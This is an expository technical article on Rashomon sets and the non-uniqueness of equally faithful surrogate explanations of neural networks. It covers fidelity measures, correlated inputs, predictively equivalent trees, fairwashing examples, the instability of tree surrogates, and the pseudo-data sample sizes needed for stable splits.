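# Rashomon sets and the non-uniqueness of equally faithful surrogate explanations

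## Surrogate models, fidelity and Rashomon sets

A surrogate model is a simple model that people fit to the behaviour of a more complicated one, usually a neural network, so that they can read the simple model as an explanation of the complicated one. A neural network turns an input such as a loan application into an output using thousands or billions of learned numbers, too many for a person to follow. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a short series of yes-or-no questions, is small enough to read. But quite different trees, with questions about different things, often match the network's answers equally well, so a close match doesn't show that the network relies on what a particular tree's questions are about. Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after a film in which several witnesses give very different accounts of one event.

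### Building a surrogate

The model being imitated is called the teacher. To build a surrogate, one runs the teacher on a set of inputs and fits the surrogate to the outputs by an ordinary fitting procedure, using them in place of the true labels. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, does this in a few lines of Python that train a small neural network, collect its predicted label for every row of the data, and fit a tree of depth three to those predictions. A tree of that size holds at most seven questions, and a reader gets the explanation by following the branches. A reader interprets a rule list by going through its conditions in order, and a linear model by looking at the sign and size of the weight on each variable.

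Because the teacher can label any input, a surrogate can also be trained on made-up inputs, called pseudo-data. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, described in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, uses pseudo-data to fit a decision tree to a neural network. Ordinary tree-fitting runs short of data because each split divides the remaining examples between two branches, leaving only a few for the lowest splits. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path so far, labels them with the network, and considers at least 1,000 instances before choosing a split. It always extends the branch with the most disagreement left to remove, estimated as the share of inputs that reach the branch times the share of those that the tree still labels differently from the network. However, it draws each variable separately, according to how common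 its values are in the training data, so some of the artificial inputs combine values that never occur together in reality.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the general form of the task. With $h$ for the teacher and $G$ for the class of permitted surrogates (all trees up to depth three, say), one looks for

$$\min_{g \in G} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g),$$

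where $L$ measures disagreement with the teacher, $R$ penalises complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The line from TREPAN to the present runs through LIME, a 2016 method that fits a small linear model to the teacher's outputs in the neighbourhood of a single input, and the approach is still in active use. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for instance, swaps LIME's linear model for a more flexible one, because the linear fits deteriorated sharply as the networks under study grew more complex.

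### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. Where the outputs are labels, it is the share of inputs on which the two labels agree. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, use this definition, which in the notation above reads

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x) = h(x)\,].$$

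Craven and Shavlik's trees had fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9% on four data sets. Such percentages should be compared with a baseline. If a network approves 95 of every 100 loan applications, a surrogate that approves every application has a fidelity of 95% even though it explains nothing.

Where the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is $R^2$ against the teacher's outputs:

$$R^2(h,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(h(x))}.$$

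A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the teacher exactly. A surrogate that always outputs the teacher's average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The formula has the same form as the standard $R^2$, but it compares the surrogate's predictions with the teacher's predictions rather than with observed outcomes.

Both measures depend on the inputs $X$. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and compared it with a linear surrogate. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range and 0.29 in the lowest tenth of incomes. A fidelity score is therefore incomplete without the inputs on which it was measured.

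### Breiman's observation and the formal set

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the name Rashomon Effect to the situation in which many different equations in one class have about the same minimum error rate. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four witnesses to a death report the same facts in court but tell very different stories. In Breiman's regression example, an analyst chooses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three possible best equations. Two share only one variable, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, and the third has no variables in common with either. An analyst would therefore report different variables as important depending on which equation they chose. Breiman found the same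 effect in neural networks. He trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman criticized statisticians who fit an equation to data and then treat it as a description of how nature produced the data. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that if many different models are equally good, such statisticians cannot determine which of them generated the data.

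Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, turn the effect into a set. Take data $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, a class of models $G$, and a loss $\phi$ that scores each prediction against the true label. The average loss of a model is $\hat L(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(g(x_i),y_i)$, and the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(G,\varepsilon) = \Big\{\, g \in G \;:\; \hat L(g) \le \min_{g' \in G} \hat L(g') + \varepsilon \,\Big\}.$$

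The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how much worse than the best model another model may be and still belong to the set. The set also depends on the model class, the data and the loss, so a problem has no single Rashomon set. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, records other names for it, including "set of good models" and "ε-level set". Some researchers make the tolerance a proportion of the best loss, as Breiman did with his 1%, rather than a fixed amount. The two conventions give different sets when the best loss is close to zero, because a proportional tolerance then allows almost no additional loss.

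### Putting the teacher in place of the truth

The Rashomon set of surrogates has the same definition with one substitution. The loss becomes $\hat L_h(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(g(x_i),h(x_i))$, with the teacher's output $h(x_i)$ where the true label $y_i$ used to stand:

$$\mathcal{R}_h(G,\varepsilon) = \Big\{\, g \in G \;:\; \hat L_h(g) \le \min_{g' \in G} \hat L_h(g') + \varepsilon \,\Big\}.$$

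If the loss is the rate at which a surrogate's labels disagree with the black box's, the Rashomon set for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ contains every surrogate whose fidelity is within two percentage points of the best. Aïvodji and colleagues use a similar set for a single fixed black box, but with a proportional tolerance.

Fitting a surrogate to a trained network's outputs instead of real labels changes the problem considerably. Real labels are noisy. If two applicants submit identical forms and one repays while the other defaults, no model can be right about both. A trained network with fixed weights gives one output per input, so the loss that remains after the best possible fit measures only the distance between the class $G$ and the function $h$. Semenova and colleagues distinguish the empirical Rashomon set, which one computes from a sample, from the true one, which depends on an unknown distribution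 and which nobody can explore. With a trained network as the target, data are no longer scarce, because one can choose the distribution of inputs and keep querying the network. Surrogates can still tie, mostly because a small tree cannot match a large network everywhere and there are many ways of nearly matching it.

The surrogates in a Rashomon set are equally faithful to the model, but they can all have low fidelity. In one of Eshbaugh's tests, a network learned $y = x \sin x$, plus a little noise, almost perfectly for $x$ between −4 and 4. The best linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of about zero, because the curve is symmetric and the best straight line through it is flat. If the inputs are evenly spread and the tolerance is 0.05 in $R^2$, lines with slopes of +0.12 and −0.12 both belong to the set. As explanations, they disagree about whether the output rises or falls with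 $x$, yet they are exactly equally faithful. A report of a Rashomon set should therefore give the best fidelity in the class along with the tolerance.

### Many networks, or many accounts of one network

Most of the literature on the Rashomon effect concerns many models of the same data. These models may work differently, in which case different explanations of them can all be correct. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives a clear example. It describes 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs with subject and object swapped, where the correct answer is that "the doctor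 visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntactic features, while those that failed relied on something close to comparing the two sentences' words regardless of order. An explanation that mentions syntax would therefore be correct for only some of the copies.

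How often equally good networks differ in this way is an open question, and finding different explanations for two networks does not prove that the networks themselves differ. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, which is clock arithmetic with 59 hours, and reported two distinct algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle. "Clock" networks add the two angles, whereas "Pizza" networks average the two points and find which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the models Zhong and colleagues had published, this time studying whole groups of neurons, and found the same disc-shaped representation in both architectures. They conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm. The BERT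 result is more secure because those networks give different answers to the same questions, a difference that does not depend on how their internals are interpreted.

Surrogates that match one fixed network equally well can still contradict each other about how it works. Suppose two decision trees each match a loan-scoring network on 96% of applicants, but one uses income and never age, while the other uses age and never income. Each description is true of its own tree, but at least one is wrong about the network, because changing age while holding income fixed either changes the network's output for some applicants or does not. Both may be wrong if the network uses age and income together. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) similarly warns engineers that equally accurate surrogates of a physical simulation can yield conflicting physical explanations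 of a single system.

The argument requires surrogates that really conflict, and some differ only in form. Two decision trees can apply their tests in a different order and still compute the same function. Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again trees", which reproduce a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) exactly on every possible input. Any two exact surrogates of the same teacher give the same output for every input, so they can differ only in form. Approximate surrogates can genuinely contradict each other, but only on inputs where at least one departs from the teacher or where nobody has checked.

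*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set of networks, and that another training run could have produced an equally good network with different internals. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to learn about language or credit risk, but much less to an auditor who has to explain the particular network that a bank is using.

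### Faithful to the network, or true of the data

A surrogate can also be faithful to its teacher but predict real outcomes poorly. In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92 to the network it was imitating. Against the actual costs, its $R^2$ was 0.67, lower than both the network's 0.87 and the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data.

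The direction of this result is almost inevitable, because the directly fitted model is the best linear predictor of costs in the data it was fitted to, and a linear model fitted to any other target can at most equal it there. The size of the gap is harder to believe. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the inputs used for scoring, a shortfall of 0.11 would mean that about 85% of the network's squared error was linear in the inputs, and a simple linear correction would have raised the network's score from 0.87 to 0.98. Some of the gap probably comes from the sample or from the way the surrogate was trained.

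Other experiments were more favourable to surrogates. In all four of Craven and Shavlik's domains, the trees they extracted from networks predicted the true labels better than trees fitted directly to the data. For heart disease, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, against 71.0% and 74.6% for two standard methods. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) likewise finds that predictors built from explanations lose little of the black box's accuracy on its data sets. Imitating a network can therefore help or hurt accuracy, and the fidelity score does not show which. On Craven and Shavlik's DNA-promoter data, the extracted tree agreed with the true label slightly more often (87.6% of test cases) than with the network it was supposed to explain (85.7%).

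## Why many surrogates fit one network equally well

Different surrogates can fit a trained network equally well for four reasons. Two input features may carry almost the same information, one function may have several written forms, the surrogates may all be too simple to match the network, or the sample of inputs may be too small to distinguish the surrogates. More data removes only the last cause. Noisy labels cannot be a cause, because the surrogates' labels are the network's outputs, which are free of noise.

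### Correlated inputs

Suppose the teacher computes $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each input has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.99. The variance of the output is $1 + 1 + 2(0.99) = 3.98$. Now take the surrogate $2x_1$, which leaves out $x_2$ altogether. Its error is $x_2 - x_1$, which has variance $1 + 1 - 2(0.99) = 0.02$, so

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.02}{3.98} \approx 0.995.$$

The surrogate $2x_2$ has the same score. A reader of one surrogate would conclude that the output depends only on $x_1$, and a reader of the other that it depends only on $x_2$, although the teacher weights the two inputs equally. If the inputs have correlation $\rho$, each surrogate's score is $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, which is 0.95 for $\rho = 0.9$, 0.67 for $\rho = 0.5$, and zero for independent inputs. With only two inputs, a high score therefore requires a strong correlation.

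These two surrogates belong to a larger set. Among all surrogates of the form $ax_1 + bx_2$, the best is the teacher itself, with an $R^2$ of 1. A tolerance of 0.01 admits any value of $a$ from about −0.41 to 2.41, so in some members of the set the output falls as $x_1$ rises, but $a + b$ can only vary between 1.8 and 2.2. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls a question about a mechanism identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer, and partially identified if the answers fall within some bounds. Here the bounds on the combined weight are tight, but the bounds on each separate weight include both positive and negative values.

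In *Why are there many equally good models?*, Parikh (2026) uses the same correlation of 0.99 in an ordinary regression example and notes that small changes to the data can then change the weights greatly while barely affecting accuracy.

If two features are perfectly correlated, an explanation that uses the wrong one can still have perfect fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two features that are always equal. Their black box outputs 1 when $x_2 \ge 0$, and the explanation outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$, so the two agree on every input that occurs.

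They then created the same problem deliberately with court records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. Their black box used race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend, and did not use prior jail terms or prior failures to appear in court. They fitted three sets of if-then rules to it:

- One used none of these four variables, and had a fidelity of 97.3%.
- One used all four, and had a fidelity of 98.9%.
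- One used the jail terms and missed court dates but neither race nor gender, and had a fidelity of 98.2%.

The last of these is wrong about all four variables but has higher fidelity than the first. In a study of 41 law students, 88% of those who saw it said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the black box. Each group had only about ten people, but the gap is very large.

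The experiment is slightly weaker evidence against fidelity than it looks. The black box was itself a set of rules of the same kind as the surrogates, so a surrogate with 100% fidelity existed, and all three explanations count as equally faithful only with a tolerance of 2.7 percentage points. With a real neural network, though, nobody would have that perfect surrogate for comparison.

No single variable has to be a near-copy of the one left out, as long as the remaining variables can reconstruct it together. Lakkaraju and Bastani put a bound on the cost. Let $L(E,B)$ be the loss of the best explanation $E$ of a black box $B$, and let $E_+$ be an explanation that avoids the forbidden variables. Then

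$$L(E_+,B) \le L(E,B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A,$$

where $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between $B$ and the best black box that does without those variables, and $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity one loses by also keeping them out of the explanation of that substitute. If race is easy to reconstruct from the other columns, $\epsilon_R$ is small. The second term should be small as well, since a substitute that never uses race ought to have a good explanation without it.

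In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated 81 data sets with different numbers of variables, correlation strengths, nonlinear terms and interactions. They trained accurate models and checked whether standard explanations of those models recovered the process that had generated the data. Of the properties they varied, correlation was the main obstacle. They also compared the ten best models for each data set, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In an extreme case, the same variable ranked first of 20 in importance for one model and eleventh for another, while the average spread was about 10% of the number of variables. This is indirect evidence about surrogates of a single network, because the ten models are separate and may really rely on different variables.

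The problem is harder to see in a table of pairwise correlations when there are many inputs. McCormick points out that high-dimensional data tend to occupy a thin part of the space of possible inputs, and that many functions can agree on that part but diverge sharply outside it. In the perfectly correlated case, the occupied part is the line $x_1 = x_2$, on which $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ are the same function. McCormick is writing about scientists who have to infer a mechanism from observations, but someone studying a network can also test it on inputs outside that line. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the teacher outputs 0, while the surrogates $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ output 2 and −2.

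### One function written in several ways

Some surrogates look different but give the same output for every input. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) describe two trees for the rule "$x_1$ AND $x_2$". One tests $x_1$ and, if it holds, then tests $x_2$. The other tests $x_2$ first. McTavish and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent because they give the same label to every input. The definition covers all possible inputs, including combinations that never occur in the data, so it is stricter than the agreement between $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ on the line $x_1 = x_2$.

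The order of the tests still affects how important each variable appears. A common measure of a variable's importance adds up how much each split on it reduces Gini impurity, the chance that two examples drawn at random from a group have different labels. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips. The rule is then true for a quarter of inputs, and the impurity at the root is $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 0.375$. The first test splits the inputs into two equal groups. The rule is false for all of one group and true for half of the other, so the average impurity is 0.25. The second test reduces it to zero. The variable tested first therefore scores 0.125 and the one tested second scores 0.25, so the order of the tests determines which variable appears twice as important as the other.

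McTavish and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale with a rule that requires ten variables to be true at once. They fitted three equivalent trees with different random seeds, and the importance of each variable varied widely between them. Some of the ten necessary variables were barely more important than two irrelevant ones. Measures that depend only on a model's outputs, such as the loss of accuracy from shuffling a variable's values, do not have this problem.

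These duplicates make up most of some Rashomon sets. On four data sets, McTavish and colleagues listed every tree up to depth three whose training objective (error plus a penalty for each leaf) was within 0.02 of the best. They counted all the trees, the trees left after removing trivial splits (final questions whose two answers lead to the same label), and the distinct functions. The numbers are averages over five parts of each data set.

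| Data set | Trees | Without trivial splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon acceptance | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Each function is represented by five to twelve trees on average, so a raw count of near-optimal trees greatly overstates the number of competing explanations. Thousands of different functions still remain on three of the four data sets, so differences in notation don't account for the whole Rashomon effect. McTavish and colleagues fitted these trees to real labels, so the proportions could differ for surrogates of a network.

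One way to detect duplicate trees is to rewrite each tree as a minimal list of sufficient conditions joined by "or", which is meant to be the same for all equivalent trees. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, show that finding this form can take time and memory that grow exponentially with the size of the tree. The method can also miss duplicates, because a formula may have several minimal forms and nondeterministic software may return different ones for two equivalent trees. They prove that equivalence can be tested in polynomial time. One such test takes each pair of leaves with different labels, one from each tree, and checks whether any input could reach both. If no pair has such an input, the trees are equivalent.

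Equivalent trees count as one surrogate when the purpose is to explain a network. They predict the same outputs and differ only in which test comes first, and a network that processes all its inputs at once need not have a first test.

### A class too simple for the teacher

Surrogates can also tie because none of them can match the teacher exactly and each fails on different inputs. Suppose a teacher outputs the majority vote of three independent yes-or-no inputs, each of which is "yes" half the time. A tree with one question can copy $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$, and each choice agrees with the teacher on 75% of inputs. The tree that copies $x_1$ is wrong only when the other two inputs both differ from $x_1$, and in those cases the trees that copy $x_2$ and $x_3$ are right. The three trees are therefore equally faithful, although they have no variable in common and no two are wrong on the same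 input. This tie doesn't depend on correlated inputs, noise or a shortage of data.

Allowing a second question on each path does not improve fidelity. With a third question, a tree can reproduce the teacher exactly, and it can begin with any of the three inputs. The exact trees are all predictively equivalent, so the real disagreement disappears once the class is large enough.

The surrogates can disagree about the shape of a relationship as well as about which variables matter. Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, construct a case with a single input spread evenly between −1 and 1. The function to match is

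$$f(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,|x|^{(\sqrt{3}-1)/2},$$

which rises steeply near zero and then flattens out. The best straight line through the origin has a slope of about 1.27. The best step function jumps from −0.73 to 0.73 at zero. Both have a mean squared error of exactly $1/\sqrt{3} - 12/(\sqrt{3}+3)^2$, or about 0.041, which is an $R^2$ of 0.93. According to the line, the output rises steadily with $x$. According to the step, only the sign of $x$ matters. At $x = 0.5$ the function is 0.78, and the step (0.73) is closer than the line (0.63). At $x = 0.01$ it is 0.19, and the line (0.01) is much closer than the step. Biecek and colleagues picked the exponent to make the tie exact, but with a tolerance of a percentage point or so one would not need to be so careful.

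Biecek and colleagues' main example has three inputs, each pair with a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is $\sin((3x_1+x_2)/5)$ plus noise, so $x_3$ has no effect. A linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network all reach an $R^2$ of 0.729 on test data. The tree uses only $x_1$. The linear model gives $x_1$ more than three times the weight of $x_2$, with a small negative weight on $x_3$. In the forest, $x_3$ matters as much as $x_2$. In the neural network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally important, and the output rises with $x_3$ in some places and falls in others. Biecek and colleagues tuned the settings and random seeds to equalise the scores, so the example shows that such disagreement is possible, without showing that it is typical. Most of the error is noise, which no model can predict. By a rough calculation, the four models would score around 0.96 with the noise-free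 sine curve as the teacher, and they would still disagree about $x_3$.

Rashomon sets may be smaller for surrogates than for models of real data. Parikh, drawing on work by Semenova and colleagues, says that the set tends to shrink when a complex function generates the labels without noise, because a more complex model then fits better. A trained network is such a function. Analysts tend to choose simpler models when data are noisy, and a larger share of a simple class is usually near its optimum. I would give this argument limited weight for surrogates, because people choose shallow trees and short rule lists for readability whether or not there is noise, and the majority vote shows that surrogates can tie even when the teacher is noise-free.

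### Finite samples

Even when one surrogate is more faithful than another, a small sample may not show it. Suppose two surrogates match a network on 96% and 95% of inputs, and never make the same mistake. On a random sample of 1,000 inputs, the less faithful one will score higher about one time in seven. On 100,000 inputs this will practically never happen. According to Parikh's general rule, the gap between a model's measured error and its true error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ measures how flexible the model class is. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as much data. A surrogate's labels come from the network it explains, so the usual remedy is to query the network more.

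More data of the same kind does not address the other causes. The $R^2$ of 0.995 for $2x_1$ does not depend on sample size, so a million more inputs with the same correlation would not change it. The 75% for each one-question tree is also exact for the whole population of inputs, and only a larger class of trees would break the tie. Predictively equivalent trees agree on every input, so no data of any kind could distinguish them. Different data, such as the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, can help with correlation, but using it changes the question rather than just the sample size.

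### Queries, surrogates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, offers one framework for all of these cases. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods can similarly return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

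The framework treats every explanation as a surrogate that has to answer questions about a network. An interpretability task has three parts:

- $\mu$ is a probability distribution over queries. A query may be "what is the output for this input?" or "what would the output be if this internal component had the value $v$?"
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the class of permitted explanations, such as shallow trees, linear models or circuits.
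- $D$ measures the discrepancy between the network's answer to a query and the surrogate's.

Writing $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer to query $q$ about the network and $S_e(q)$ for the answer from explanation $e$, the expected error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big].$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ minimises this error, apart from symmetries we agree in advance to ignore, such as treating predictively equivalent trees as the same explanation. Ordinary fidelity is a special case. If the queries cover only the network's labels on inputs from a data set, and $D$ is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, then $L_\mu$ is one minus the fidelity.

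Four things can go wrong, and the examples above illustrate three of them. Estimation error is variation from sources such as limited samples and random seeds, and it can make the 95% surrogate beat the 96% one. Misspecification means that even the best explanation in the class fits poorly, as with the one-question trees, whose error is at least 25%. These trees also show non-identifiability, because three incompatible explanations share that minimum error.

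The remaining failure is a mismatch between the claim and the measurement. If someone reports the 98.2% fidelity of the bail rules as evidence that the black box does not use race, the number may be accurate, but it measures how closely the rules match the black box's outputs, not whether the black box relies on race. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example from inside a network. Méloux and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activations, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer could a statistical test distinguish them from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A successful probe shows that one can read the sentiment from the activations, but not that training taught BERT to compute it.

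An identifiable task can still have a large Rashomon set, and this matters in practice. In the earlier example, $f = x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.99, suppose any linear surrogate is allowed. Only $x_1 + x_2$ has zero error, so the task is identifiable, and a least-squares fit to a few exact outputs would find it. Yet some surrogates within 0.01 of its $R^2$ have a negative weight. Parikh relates the two ideas by describing partial identification as a Rashomon effect with a tolerance of zero that persists however much data one has. If the class does not contain the teacher, there is no particular reason to believe the best surrogate over one whose $R^2$ is 0.005 lower.

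### Underspecification and overdetermination

Non-identifiability has two sources in this framework. The first is underspecification, where the evidence or the explanation class constrains the answer too little, so several explanations fit. The second is overdetermination, where several parts of the network are each sufficient for the same behaviour. For example, if two separate pathways compute the same answer, an explanation that contains only one of them can reproduce the output perfectly. Méloux and colleagues associate underspecification mainly with methods that predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, and overdetermination mainly with methods that intervene on a network's components, such as circuit search.

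The remedy for underspecification is to restrict the class of explanations, for example by penalising complexity. For overdetermination, it is to ask richer questions, usually by intervening on particular components.

Restricting the class, however, can make an identifiable task non-identifiable. Suppose an analyst of $f = x_1 + x_2$ wants a simpler explanation and permits only one variable. This removes the unique best surrogate and leaves an exact tie between one that uses $x_1$ and one that uses $x_2$. Preferring the simpler surrogate can't break the tie, since the two are equally simple. Restricting the class helps when it removes wrong explanations and keeps the right one, but a readable class seldom contains an exact copy of a neural network. For correlated inputs, it is better to test the network on cases where the candidate explanations give different answers, as Méloux and colleagues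 recommend for overdetermination.

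## Instability of tree and rule surrogates across repeated fits

When several surrogates are almost equally faithful, random variation in the sample can determine which one a fitting procedure returns. Fitting a decision tree twice to the same network, with the same settings but newly drawn pseudo-data, may therefore produce two different explanations.

### How a near-tie at the root changes the whole tree

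Standard tree-fitting is greedy. The algorithm tries every question on all the inputs and keeps the one that gives the two resulting groups the lowest average Gini impurity. It then repeats the search inside each group and never reconsiders an earlier question.

Suppose a network approves loan applicants who have either a high income and a steady job, or large savings and a guarantor. The four properties are independent. High income and a steady job each occur in 40.24% of applicants, and large savings and a guarantor each occur in 40%. An analyst wants a tree with at most two questions on any path.

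1. At the root, a split on income leaves an average impurity of 0.3618 and a split on savings leaves 0.3628, a gap of 0.001.
2. If income wins, the best next question for high-income applicants is whether they have a steady job. Among low-income applicants, no single further question finds a group that the network mostly approves. The finished tree therefore approves people with a high income and a steady job, and refuses everyone else.
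3. If savings wins, the same steps produce a tree that approves people with large savings and a guarantor, and refuses everyone else.

The first tree matches the network on 86.6% of applicants and the second on 86.4%, but they disagree with each other about 27% of applicants and have no deciding variable in common. On a random sample of 1,000 inputs, savings scores better than income about 47% of the time, so the explanation depends on little more than a coin toss. (Income ties exactly with job, and savings with guarantor, but starting from the other member of a pair leads to the same rule.)

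Numerical variables add a more gradual instability. Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, describe how a small shift in the root's cut-off changes which inputs reach the next node, which shifts the cut-off there, and so on. After a few levels, the shift can be large enough to change which variable a node splits on. Trees fitted to ordinary data have the same weakness. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, cite Breiman's observation that removing 2–3% of the training data can produce quite a different tree.

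### Measuring the instability

The simplest measure is to refit the tree many times, count the distinct structures, and note how often the most common one appears. This measure is strict because two predictively equivalent trees count as different if they apply the same splits in a different order. If a structure includes the exact cut-offs, trees that differ only in splitting at "income above 40,000" or "income above 40,100" also count as different.

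A more forgiving measure compares how two trees divide up the inputs. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, use the Rand index, which comes from research on clustering. Take $n$ inputs and consider every pair of them. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of pairs that share a leaf in both trees, and $n_{00}$ the number that fall in different leaves in both trees. Then

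$$RI = \frac{n_{11} + n_{00}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

The index is 1 when the two trees divide the inputs identically, whatever splits they use, but unrelated trees also score well above 0. After trivial splits are removed, the two loan trees have three leaves each and divide the applicants in statistically independent ways, yet their Rand index is 0.51. Two unrelated trees with 16 equally large leaves would score 0.88, because any large tree puts most pairs of inputs in different leaves. Herbinger and colleagues therefore compare only trees with the same number of leaves, and report the spread in the number of leaves separately.

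That spread can be wide even when fidelity barely changes. In one of their simulations, the teacher was XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, and the surrogates were trees with a linear model in each leaf. Across 100 repetitions with the same algorithm and setting, the surrogates had from 2 to 14 leaves, while their $R^2$ on test data averaged 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.006. Each repetition also refitted the teacher, which may explain some of the variation.

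All these measures depend on how much the data change between fits. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, measured how often a test case's predicted label changed after refitting a decision tree that assigns causes of death from interviews with relatives. The average was 0.002 when they left out one training example at a time and 0.317 when they redrew the whole training set with replacement. A surrogate would naturally be refitted on a completely new batch of pseudo-data, which is closer to the second case. Both figures measure changes in predictions, but a tree's structure can change even when its predictions stay the same.

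### Drawing enough pseudo-data to settle each split

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) makes the tree reproducible by querying the teacher on more pseudo-data at each node until a fresh batch would very probably lead to the same split.

Consider a split that sends a share $\pi_l$ of inputs to the left and $\pi_r$ to the right. Let $\theta_{l,j}$ and $\theta_{r,j}$ be the average probability that the teacher gives to class $j$ on each side. The Gini index of the split is

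$$g = 1 - \pi_l \sum_j \theta_{l,j}^2 - \pi_r \sum_j \theta_{r,j}^2,$$

which is the average impurity after splitting, so lower is better. In practice one has only an estimate $\hat g$ from $n$ pseudo-inputs. This estimate is a smooth function of averages, and averages of many independent draws approximately follow a normal distribution. For two candidate splits, the estimated difference $\hat\Delta = \hat g_1 - \hat g_2$ therefore has the approximate distribution

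$$\hat\Delta \sim N\!\left(\Delta, \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference. Zhou and colleagues write $\sigma^2$ as $\Theta^T \Sigma\, \Theta$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the teacher's outputs on the two sides of both splits, and $\Theta$ contains the rates at which the Gini difference changes with each average. Both can come from the pseudo-data already in hand.

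Now imagine a second batch of the same size, with an estimated difference $\hat\Delta^*$. The two batches vary independently around the same $\Delta$, so the difference between their estimates has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. Having seen the first batch, one predicts

$$\hat\Delta^* \sim N\!\left(\hat\Delta, \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right).$$

The second batch will put the same split ahead with a predicted probability above $1-\alpha$ if

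$$|\hat\Delta| > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.28 for $\alpha = 0.1$. (The published inequality lacks a minus sign, and the absolute value avoids the problem.) Putting the true gap in place of its estimate and solving for $n$ gives the number of pseudo-inputs required:

$$n > \frac{2\sigma^2 z_\alpha^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

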